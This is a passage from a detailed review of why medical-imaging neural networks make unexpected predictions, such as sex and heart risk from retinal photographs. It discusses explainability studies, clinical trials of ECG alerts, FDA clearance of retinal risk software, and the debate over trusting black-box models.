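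Eye size might explain several of these signs. The men's eyes were 25.7 mm long on average and the women's 24.8 mm. A formula that only estimated eye length would have an AUC of about 0.67, well below 0.779. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a study of people aged 40 or over in Kumejima, Japan, reports that within each sex, longer eyes tended to have more masculine-looking retinas. Eye length and sex are therefore hard to separate completely.

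The study tested 39 measurements without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. The volunteers were also young and mostly short-sighted, and short-sightedness stretches the eye and affects its colour. But similar measurements predicted sex slightly better in older Japanese adults. The Kumejima paper contrasts a score of 80.4% with the 97% from Poplin's network and concludes that the known measurements are insufficient.

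### Clues to where the signal lies

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result for sex. Their letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, was a reply to the Yamashita team's paper of the same title. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) soon came close to Poplin's result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with an AUC of 0.93. Doctors built the network without writing any code and trained it on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs.

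The network was right for 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but only 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea. Korot's team take this as a sign that the network relies on the fovea, but diseased eyes could also differ in other ways, such as having older patients or less clear photographs. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* reports an AUC of 0.96 for people aged 40 to 65 and 0.90 for people over 65, so age alone could lower accuracy. Covering the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes would be a better test.

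Other evidence points to both the fovea and the optic disc. Poplin's heat maps marked the disc far more often for sex than for any other attribute. Ilanchezian (2021) used a network designed to be easier to interpret and found that most of the evidence for "male" came from the disc, while most of the evidence for "female" came from the macula, the area around the fovea. The study didn't identify which features of either area mattered.

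OCT scans show the depth of the retina, which photographs do not. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a study by Munk and colleagues in which a network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs, 0.84 from single OCT slices and 0.90 from whole OCT volumes. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Yamashita's team, that the centre of the fovea is thicker in men. Thickness might affect the colour of a photograph, as it seems to in macular edema, but nobody has shown that networks recognise sex this way.

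### From a network's pictures to tested differences

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used explanations of a network to generate ideas to test, without assuming the explanations were correct. They trained a network to predict sex from about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. It performed much worse than Poplin's, with an AUC of 0.66 on test images from one source and 0.73 on those from another.

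The team then looked at heat maps and pictures made by altering a photograph to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". These pictures are crude counterfactual images, since the method doesn't require them to look real. The male versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels. Their optic discs also had sharper edges, while the discs in the female versions faded.

From this the team wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men". They tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used in training, and nine passed. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, taken from the team's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023).

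| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area covered by vessels, upper temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
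| Area covered by vessels, lower temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference shrank in the second test. Selecting measurements because they passed the first test favours those whose differences were exaggerated by chance, so the values in the first column were bound to be too high. A study that had ended after the first test would have reported that men have clearly larger optic discs.

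In the second test, the team also corrected for the number of hypotheses, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. Keeping only the results that stay below 0.05 limits the expected share of false findings among them to about 5%.

Two of the five confirmed differences, those in vessel length and coverage, are less secure than the others. The reported p-values fit one-sided tests, which count a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team made its predictions beforehand, but two-sided tests would double the p-values for these two differences to about 0.09 and 0.10. The 400 photographs also came from only 297 people. A person's two eyes tend to be alike, but the tests treated them as independent, which makes all the p-values somewhat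 too small.

The darker area around men's optic discs has the best support, because Yamashita's team, working in a different country with different equipment, had also found lower green and blue brightness there in men. Delavari's team checked whether harmless abnormalities near the disc could explain the difference. When they removed the affected photographs, it fell from 0.24 to 0.20 standard deviations and the p-value rose to 0.053. The smaller sample alone could account for the higher p-value.

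Differences in photograph quality could also explain the vessel findings. The software that traced the vessels finds more thin branches in a sharp, high-contrast photograph than in a dull one. If men's photographs were slightly clearer, men would appear to have more branches.

The retest shows that the sexes differ in these features, but not that the network uses them. The preprint argues that the confirmed differences "represent those that are used by the CNN model", because the hypotheses came from the network alone. But the heat maps behind those hypotheses came from Guided Grad-CAM, which gave almost the same map for trained and random networks in Adebayo's tests. To show that the network uses these features, the team would have had to thicken the vessels or darken the area around the disc in a photograph and measure how the network's score changed.

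### Whether doctors can learn the difference

Delavari's team then tried to teach people the differences. In each trial, participants saw a photograph of a man's retina beside one of a woman's and tried to pick the man's. The share of correct choices can therefore be compared directly with an AUC.

Before training, 26 ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and 31 people with no experience of retinal images were right 52.0% of the time, so medical expertise gave no advantage. In about 15 minutes of training, participants saw a presentation on the differences, with examples, and then practised on 50 pairs with feedback after each.

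The ophthalmologists averaged 74.3% during practice. In the test afterwards, without feedback, they scored 2.63 standard deviations higher than before training. If that refers to the spread of their scores before training, the gain is about 17 percentage points, to roughly 69%.

Those results are surprisingly good. If the five confirmed differences were independent, combining them would give a separation of 0.55 standard deviations and an AUC of about 0.65. The real values are probably lower, because four of the five describe the same vessels. The doctors may have learned other differences from the feedback, or the pairs they saw may have been easier than the photographs in the retest. Comparing them with a group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation would show how much the named features contributed.

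The experiment shows that people can see at least part of the signal. Ophthalmologists hadn't learned to see it because nobody had needed them to.

### How much of the accuracy the named features recover

Retinal features measured by hand predict sex with an AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.97 for the best network. Guessing gives 0.5, so the measured features provide about two thirds of the network's improvement over guessing. The gap is larger than this fraction suggests, because AUC gets harder to raise as it approaches 1.

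The squared separations of independent features add up, as shown in the theory section, so comparing them is fairer than comparing AUCs. The measured features' AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a separation of 1.2 standard deviations, and the network's AUC of 0.97 to a separation of 2.7. The squares are about 1.5 and 7.1, so the measured features account for only about a fifth of what the network extracts. The same calculation for macular edema gives about four fifths.

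The comparison is rough because the measurements and the network's score come from different people and cameras. Researchers could compare them directly by measuring the known features in the UK Biobank photographs and checking how well those features predict sex. They could then test whether the network can still tell men from women when their measurements match.

The networks predict sex better when trained on more photographs. The preprint's best network, trained on 3,306 photographs, had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.93 for Korot's and 0.97 for Poplin's, which was trained on about 1.8 million. We would expect this if the retina contains many weak signs of sex and networks learn more of them from larger datasets. Studying Delavari's small network could therefore reveal only the signs that it had learned. Finding what raises the AUC from 0.8 to 0.97 probably requires studying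 a stronger network.

### Breaking a representation into nameable parts

Another approach is to look for understandable parts inside the network's representation, without generating images. The representation is a list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually because each usually contributes to several concepts. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to convert this list into a much longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero, hoping that each nonzero entry stands for one concept.

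For example, a representation with two numbers can store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An image that contains only the second concept gives −0.5 and 0.87, and neither number represents a concept by itself. The autoencoder multiplies these numbers by the corresponding numbers in each direction and adds the products, which gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. If it keeps only the largest value and sets the others to 0, the list 0, 1, 0 identifies the second concept. Multiplying each direction by its entry in the list and adding the results gives back the original two numbers.

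Nobody knows the directions in advance. Training finds them by reducing the squared difference between the original representation and the rebuilt one, while allowing only a few entries to be active.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on representations of 909,873 image slices from CT and MRI scans. They took the representations from two large pretrained networks, the medical image model BiomedParse and the general image model DINOv3, and used BiomedParse with random weights as a control.

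| Network | R² of the rebuilt representation | AUC on anatomical tasks, full representation | Share of that AUC kept by 10 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | 87.8% |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | 82.4% |

An autoencoder can reach a high R² even if the representation it rebuilds contains little useful information. The random network's representations also gave an R² of up to 0.915, but the AUC from their sparse entries was only 0.61 to 0.65.

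The 87.8% is a share of the AUC, and 87.8% of 0.907 is about 0.80. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of 0.907. The ten entries retain about 73% of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's, which is still a lot for ten numbers from a list of thousands.

To name the entries, Wesp's team showed a language model the pictures that activated each entry most strongly. The model wrote a description, and a separate run of the same model tried to pick that description out of five. It ranked the right one first for 70 of 100 entries from BiomedParse and 83 of 100 from DINOv3, when guessing would give 20. No human expert checked the names. The team also gave the model facts such as the patient's age and sex for writing the descriptions, so a description that mentions age isn't evidence that age was visible in the picture.

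This study used ordinary tasks, such as recognising anatomy. It extends an earlier chest X-ray study that used sparse autoencoders to help write radiology reports, and neither was an attempt to explain an unexpected prediction. The difficult step in doing so would be naming the entries. If an entry responded to some unknown sign of sex in the retina, the images that activated it most strongly would all come from men, and the obvious label would be "male", which would repeat the prediction without explaining it. RadDiff's reliance on captions causes a similar problem with X-rays.

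A sparse autoencoder could still help by dividing one puzzling prediction into several smaller ones. Researchers could switch off one entry at a time to see which ones change the prediction of sex, then use a generator to show how each of those entries alters a retinal photograph. They would then have to measure those alterations in new patients, as Delavari's team did.

### Physicians and generated images in skin cancer

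DeGrave, who led the COVID-19 study described earlier, worked with another group that similarly combined generated images with expert judgement, this time for skin cancer. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023) examined five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. For each classifier, the researchers generated pairs of very similar images that received different predictions, and dermatologists described the medically meaningful differences between them.

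The classifiers relied partly on signs that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. They also relied on features that shouldn't matter, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map could have marked the surrounding skin, but it could not have shown a shift in colour balance, because that affects every pixel.

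Dermatologists could sort the changes into sensible and suspicious ones because they already know what melanoma looks like. An ophthalmologist who compares male and female versions of a retina can describe the changes just as well, but can't sort them because she doesn't already know how male and female retinas differ. She needs measurements from new patients to find out whether the sexes really differ in those ways, and separate edits to the images to find out whether the network's predictions depend on those differences.

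## Clinicians, trials and regulators: acting without an explanation

Hospitals may start using a model long before anyone knows which features it relies on. Developers often give doctors a heat map, partly to help them notice when the model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians.

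The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients they also saw a model's assessment, and a random half of the clinicians saw heat maps with it. The team had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

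| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased models was far larger than the benefit from the standard ones. Heat maps reduced that harm by an estimated 2 points, leaving about four fifths of it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat or not at all.

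This was a fairly easy test for an explanation, because the clinicians knew what pneumonia looks like and had the X-ray and the patient's history in front of them. A doctor who receives a heart-risk score from a retinal photograph, with a heat map over the vessels, has much less to compare it with. But the clinicians used these models only briefly, in a survey. Someone who used the same model every day might learn where it tends to fail.

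The type of explanation also affects how doctors respond. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic suggestions. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant part of the X-ray, while others saw similar images from past cases. When the suggestion was correct, physicians who saw the box were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, so the box did not help them reject bad advice.

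Some doctors already use unexplained predictions routinely. Severance Hospital in South Korea adopted Dr. Noon CVD, software that estimates heart risk from retinal photographs, in January 2024, and its use there has grown from about 100 tests a month to as many as 500. Kim Hye-kyung, an endocrinologist at the hospital, told the Korean newspaper Money Today that the software finds vessel problems that eye doctors had missed in the same kind of photograph, and she described the lack of a visible sign as an advantage.

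The interview is promotional, and the growth in tests shows only that doctors are willing to order them. Kim also says the software is 90% as accurate as a heart CT scan. That figure means little unless we know what both tests were used to predict. If eye doctors can't see the vessel problems, only other tests or the patients' later health can show whether the software was right.

### Trials of alerts from the electrocardiogram

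Researchers have tested some ECG models in randomised trials, which give better evidence of what happens when doctors receive the predictions. The first large trial concerned the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction may cause no symptoms, and a doctor reading the ECG can miss it. A heart ultrasound (echocardiogram) measures the ejection fraction directly. Sau and Ng report that a network could detect a low ejection fraction from the ECG with an AUC of 0.93.

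*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this network in practice. The trial randomised 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the network's results or continue with usual care. Randomising teams rather than individual patients makes sense because a doctor who has seen alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently.

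Doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients whose teams received results and 1.6% of the others, a difference of about one diagnosis for every 200 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61), so the true benefit could be very small. The two groups had a similar number of echocardiograms overall, so the extra diagnoses came from better choices about whom to scan.

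Even with the alerts, only about half of the patients with a positive result had an echocardiogram, compared with 38% of patients in the usual-care group whose ECGs would have given a positive result. The trial therefore measured both the network's performance and the doctors' responses. A more persuasive alert might have led to more diagnoses, but also to more scans of healthy people.

The doctors didn't need to know why the network had flagged a patient, because the echocardiogram would show whether the flag was correct. Sau and Ng point out that most uses of ECG models involve a confirmatory test before any major change in treatment. They mention one possible exception, giving blood thinners to people who a model predicts will develop atrial fibrillation. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and no scan can confirm that someone will develop a condition years from now. Sau and Ng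 say that such a policy would need its own clinical trials.

A prediction of death also cannot be confirmed in advance. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested a network that uses an ECG to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. Physicians in the intervention group received a warning when a patient's estimated risk was high.

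| Deaths within 90 days | With alerts | Without alerts | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Patients with high-risk ECGs | 16.0% | 23.0% | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means a lower rate of death with alerts. The two rows are consistent. If about a tenth of the patients had high-risk ECGs, 7 fewer deaths per 100 of them would account for the whole difference of 0.7 per 100 among all patients. We would expect the difference to come from this group, since the warnings concerned only them. The result was important because, when Sau and Ng wrote in 2023, no one had shown that ECG models improve patients' outcomes.

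The reason the alerts worked is less clear. Patients with high-risk ECGs received more intensive care when their doctors got alerts. In an exploratory analysis, 0.2% of these patients died of heart causes when their doctors got alerts, compared with 2.4% when they did not. That accounts for about 2 of the 7 deaths avoided per 100 patients, so most of the difference was in deaths from other causes. The network may have identified patients who were very ill in general, and the alerts may have prompted doctors to look at them again.

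If so, a simpler score might have worked as well. The comparison group received no alert, so the trial can't show whether the network did better than a warning based on age, pulse and blood tests. It does show whether the alert reduces deaths at a hospital, which is what the hospital is most likely to ask, but not whether the hidden information in the ECG was necessary.

Later trials have tested the method in other patients. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,195 women in Nigeria who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Screening with a digital stethoscope that also records an ECG found a weak heart in 4.1% of the women, compared with 2.0% under usual care. When the network used a standard 12-lead ECG, the figure was 3.4%, which was not a statistically significant improvement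 over usual care. Again, the benefit was extra diagnoses that an echocardiogram could confirm. The trial was too small to show whether screening reduced deaths.

### What it means to match a risk calculator

Developers of retinal heart-risk software have mostly relied on weaker evidence than this. CLAiR, made by Toku, uses retinal photographs to identify people at elevated risk of cardiovascular disease. A 2026 evaluation, whose lead author works for Toku, covered 874 participants, of whom 26% were at elevated risk. The software flagged 91.1% of those at elevated risk (its sensitivity) and correctly classified 86.2% of the others as not at elevated risk (its specificity).

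These percentages imply roughly the following numbers of people:

| | Elevated risk | Not elevated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 207 | 89 | 296 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 558 | 578 |
| Total | 227 | 647 | 874 |

Of the 296 people flagged, 207 (70%) were at elevated risk. This share depends on how common elevated risk is. If 10% of an optician's customers were at elevated risk and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the share would fall to 42%.

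"At elevated risk" here means that an ordinary risk calculator put people in that category, not that they later had a heart attack. Suppose the average ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is 12% for people above the calculator's threshold and 3% for people below it. Then about 9% of those flagged would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, even though the calculator puts 70% of them at elevated risk.

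Agreeing with a calculator is also much easier than predicting the disease. If CLAiR's scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, its sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUC of about 0.96. In Poplin's study, the calculator SCORE predicted cardiac events with an AUC of 0.72. Software that copied SCORE perfectly would have had an AUC of 1.0 for agreement with SCORE, but 0.72 for predicting events.

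Risk calculators include age and sex, and networks can estimate both from the retina very well. Much of the agreement could therefore come from those two facts, which any clinic already has on file. Testing this requires the age-and-sex baseline described in the section on confounding.

The software could still be useful. *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026), a short article about a rival product, points out that clinics already own retinal cameras for diabetic eye screening, and that patients needn't fast or give blood. Someone who visits an optician but never a doctor might learn from a photograph that she should have her blood pressure and cholesterol checked. Imperfect agreement with a calculator may be good enough for that purpose, provided that false alarms don't send too many healthy people to the doctor.

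### Mediwhale's American clearance

On 27 November 2026, Mediwhale (2026), the South Korean company that makes Dr. Noon CVD, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its retinal software 510(k) clearance. For this clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold in the United States. According to Yesil, the cleared product predicts the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which means heart attacks, strokes and other harm from fatty deposits in the arteries.

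The comparison device matters because equivalence to another cardiovascular risk score would be much more relevant to predicting heart attacks than equivalence to software that looks for eye disease in the same kind of photograph. In February, Glance (2026), an eye-care newsletter, expected the software to need De Novo authorisation, the route for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market.

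FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) put software for diagnosing retinal disease in class II, a middle-risk category, and set special requirements for it. Caristo Diagnostics (2026) announced in July that it had received FDA De Novo authorisation for CaRi-Heart, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease from a CT scan of the heart. A De Novo decision creates a device type to which later products can be compared.

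CaRi-Heart bases its score on changes it measures in the fat around the coronary arteries, which its maker attributes to inflammation of the vessels. A cardiologist can question that explanation or look for evidence against it. By contrast, a neural network's retinal score may come with no proposed sign for her to question.

The best public evidence on a clearance is normally FDA's decision summary, which describes the intended use, the comparison device and the testing. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency adds devices whose summaries aren't yet public to its list of AI devices in a later update, so a recent clearance may not be listed yet. Until the summary is available, readers can't tell from a company's announcement whether FDA accepted later heart attacks, CT findings or a risk calculator as the standard of accuracy.

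MedPath's *Mediwhale Pursues FDA Approval for AI Retinal Scan to Detect Cardiovascular Risk* had reported earlier that the FDA wanted data from Hispanic patients before it would consider approval. The request was sensible because the retinal networks that Rim's team trained did much worse on their only European test group.

An FDA decision on comparable software, which predicts a baby's delivery date from ultrasound images, gives some idea of what the agency may ask for. According to Innolitics, a website that republishes FDA records, the developer must test the software on independent data from the intended patients, compare its predictions with known deliveries, and report the results for demographic subgroups and relevant confounders. The software must also display its limitations and warnings to the user.

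Under these requirements, the developer must show that the prediction is reliable and run the confounder tests that many published studies leave out. The developer must also compare the predictions with real births, which is a stricter test than checking that they agree with a calculator. That comparison can be done within months, whereas a ten-year heart risk takes ten years to check in new patients. Stored photographs can shorten the wait if researchers already know what happened to the patients, but the cameras that took them may be out of date.

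### When American law asks for a reason

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so the developers of a retinal risk score can't avoid FDA review, however well they explain it.

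FDA has since relaxed its treatment of some risk scores, in guidance that Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* dates to 6 January 2026. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* gives the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure. FDA says it would use enforcement discretion for this software, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the usual requirements.

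When software calculates a patient's risk from facts such as smoking history, a doctor can check each one. If the smoking history is wrong, she can correct it and see whether the risk changes. She can't do this with a score calculated from a retinal image, even when both kinds of software give the same number. The difference in regulation is therefore fairly reasonable, though a doctor who knows the inputs may still be unable to follow the calculation.

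European rules have also allowed this kind of prediction. Asia Economy's *Mediwale's DrNoon Approved as 'Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Medical Device'* reports that Mediwhale obtained certification for a product combining its heart-risk software with software for detecting eye disease. The EU's medical device regulation requires clinical evidence and continued monitoring after sale.

Neither kind of approval shows that patients will live longer. Yesil warns that clearance confirms technical accuracy but not whether people will take more of their medication or have fewer heart attacks. To find out, researchers would have to randomise clinics to use the software or not, as Yao's team did with the ECG network, and follow the patients for years.

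Hospitals often say that a doctor will make the final decision. *Retinal Photos Can Help Assess Cardiovascular Health, Too* (Jang, 2026) describes this arrangement at Ilsan Paik Hospital in South Korea, which adopted Dr. Noon CVD in November 2026. Specialists there treat the retinal score as reference material and make the diagnosis after considering symptoms, medical history and other tests. This works well if the other tests can show that the score is wrong. But if a patient has a high retinal score and normal blood pressure, cholesterol and CT results, the specialist has to decide, with little help from her expertise, whether the software has failed or has found something the other tests missed.

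### Whether demonstrated reliability is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends using unexplained predictions. He argues that medicine has never required doctors to know why something works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still don't know exactly how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. In his view, careful testing deserves more trust than a convincing explanation of how a treatment works.

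Sau and Ng describe a similar argument and add that doctors can't always explain their own decisions. They favour a compromise in which developers provide some explanation without having to make the whole model understandable. This is reasonable but vague, because they don't say how much explanation would be enough for a prediction that nobody can check.

Lin's trial supports London's argument. Nobody could verify the predicted risk of death at the bedside, but fewer patients died when doctors received the warnings. If those hospitals had refused to use the alert until someone had explained it, more patients would probably have died.

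The comparison with aspirin is weaker for retinal scores. Doctors rely on aspirin because trials measured what happened to the people who took it, whereas the CLAiR study measured agreement with a calculator. Manufacturers also keep the chemical in aspirin the same from year to year, but the images given to an unchanged neural network can change when a clinic buys a new camera or a technician adjusts the lighting.

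In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a model whose workings she can't follow if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. They look for four kinds of support for this reliability: verification and validation of the software, tests of its robustness, a history of successful or failed use, and expert knowledge. They add that a doctor who is justified in believing a result also needs ethical reasons to be justified in acting on it.

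An unexpected prediction is harder to justify than an ordinary diagnosis. Experts can help design the tests, but they can't tell from a retina whether the patient is a man or will have a heart attack. A record of successful use also takes a long time to build if each prediction covers ten years. Developers can still test validity and robustness, so most of the justification has to come from those tests.

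The distinction between believing a prediction and acting on it also applies to the pneumonia model. A doctor could have been right to believe its low risk scores for patients with asthma and still wrong to give those patients less care. Durán and Jongsma's account allows for this, but the reliability tests alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can understand, rather than explain black boxes afterwards. An added explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, she argues, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. She thinks interpretable models are often no less accurate, and suggests that nobody should use a black box for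 certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Her proposal has quite different consequences for different predictions:

| Prediction | Interpretable alternative | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac events, UK Biobank | Five ordinary factors, AUC 0.72 | Photograph, AUC 0.70 |
| Macular edema | Two measured signs, AUC 0.82 | Photograph, AUC 0.85 |
| Sex from the retina | Measured features, AUC about 0.80 | Photograph, AUC 0.97 |

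Rudin seems to be right about cardiac events, because smoking, blood pressure and the other three factors predicted them at least as well as the photograph did, and a doctor can check a prediction made from those factors. For macular edema, a clinic might accept a small loss of accuracy in order to use two signs it can see. No known set of measurements predicts sex nearly as well as the network does, so Rudin's rule wouldn't forbid the network, and she could only ask researchers to keep looking. The same situation could arise with a dangerous disease if its sign were equally hidden.

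For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. Such a network might match a patient's optic disc to the disc of a man in the training data. Doctors would know which two discs the network had compared, but not whether colour, size or the vessels made them alike. Heat maps leave the same gap. An interpretable design makes the relevant feature easier to find, but it can't supply a medical meaning that nobody has discovered yet.

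The two sides disagree less about evidence than their papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi's team also doubts that current explanations help with individual patients and puts its hopes in thorough validation. A trial could meet much of both demands by including a third group whose doctors receive a simple, interpretable score. In Lin's study, a third group would have shown whether the ECG network saved more lives than a warning based on ordinary measurements. If it did, London's argument for using the network would be much stronger, and Rudin's rule would permit it.

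### When the cameras or the patients change

A trial tests one version of a model together with the machines that supply its images, the way doctors receive its results, and the patients who come in. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* (Szabo, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes that can make an accurate model fail: equipment differs between makers, staff take images differently, patients vary in health and build, and experts label the same images differently.

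Szabo and colleagues also explain that doctors trust the ejection fraction measured by echocardiography because they have learned from years of experience what it means and where it goes wrong. When software measures it by tracing the outline of the heart chamber, a doctor who sees an implausible result can inspect the outline and redraw it. When software estimates the number directly from the image, there is no outline to correct. Unexpected predictions never come with one either, so their failures have to be found in some other way.

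High overall accuracy can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients photographed on a hospital's usual cameras but only 50% of those photographed on a new one. If a tenth of patients are photographed on the new camera, the overall accuracy is still 90.5%. A doctor who knew that the model relied on, say, the colour around the optic disc would be wary of a camera with a different colour balance. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to treat every change of equipment as a possible problem.

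Some failures show up quickly even when the predicted disease takes years to appear. If a new camera raised every CLAiR score by half a standard deviation, the ranking of patients would stay the same, but at the old threshold the share of people not at elevated risk who were wrongly flagged would double from 14% to 28%. The software would flag 46% of the evaluation group instead of 34%. A hospital that counted its flags each month would soon notice the increase.

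If a model's scores shifted at a clinic, staff wouldn't know at first whether the camera or the patients had changed. They could find out by photographing the same people with the old and new cameras on the same day and comparing the scores. The patients' hearts don't change between the two photographs, so a consistent difference must come from the cameras or the way staff use them. Staff could run this test without explaining the model or waiting to see which patients have heart attacks.

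A change of patients is harder to deal with, because researchers cannot vary one person's ancestry or medical history. Szabo and colleagues recommend varied training data, checks of image quality, external validation by independent researchers, and warnings when a new image is unlike those in the training set. Such a warning would help with a blurred photograph, but a retina can look ordinary even when its relation to heart disease differs from that in the original population. To discover that difference, researchers have to follow patients from the new population and record who becomes ill.
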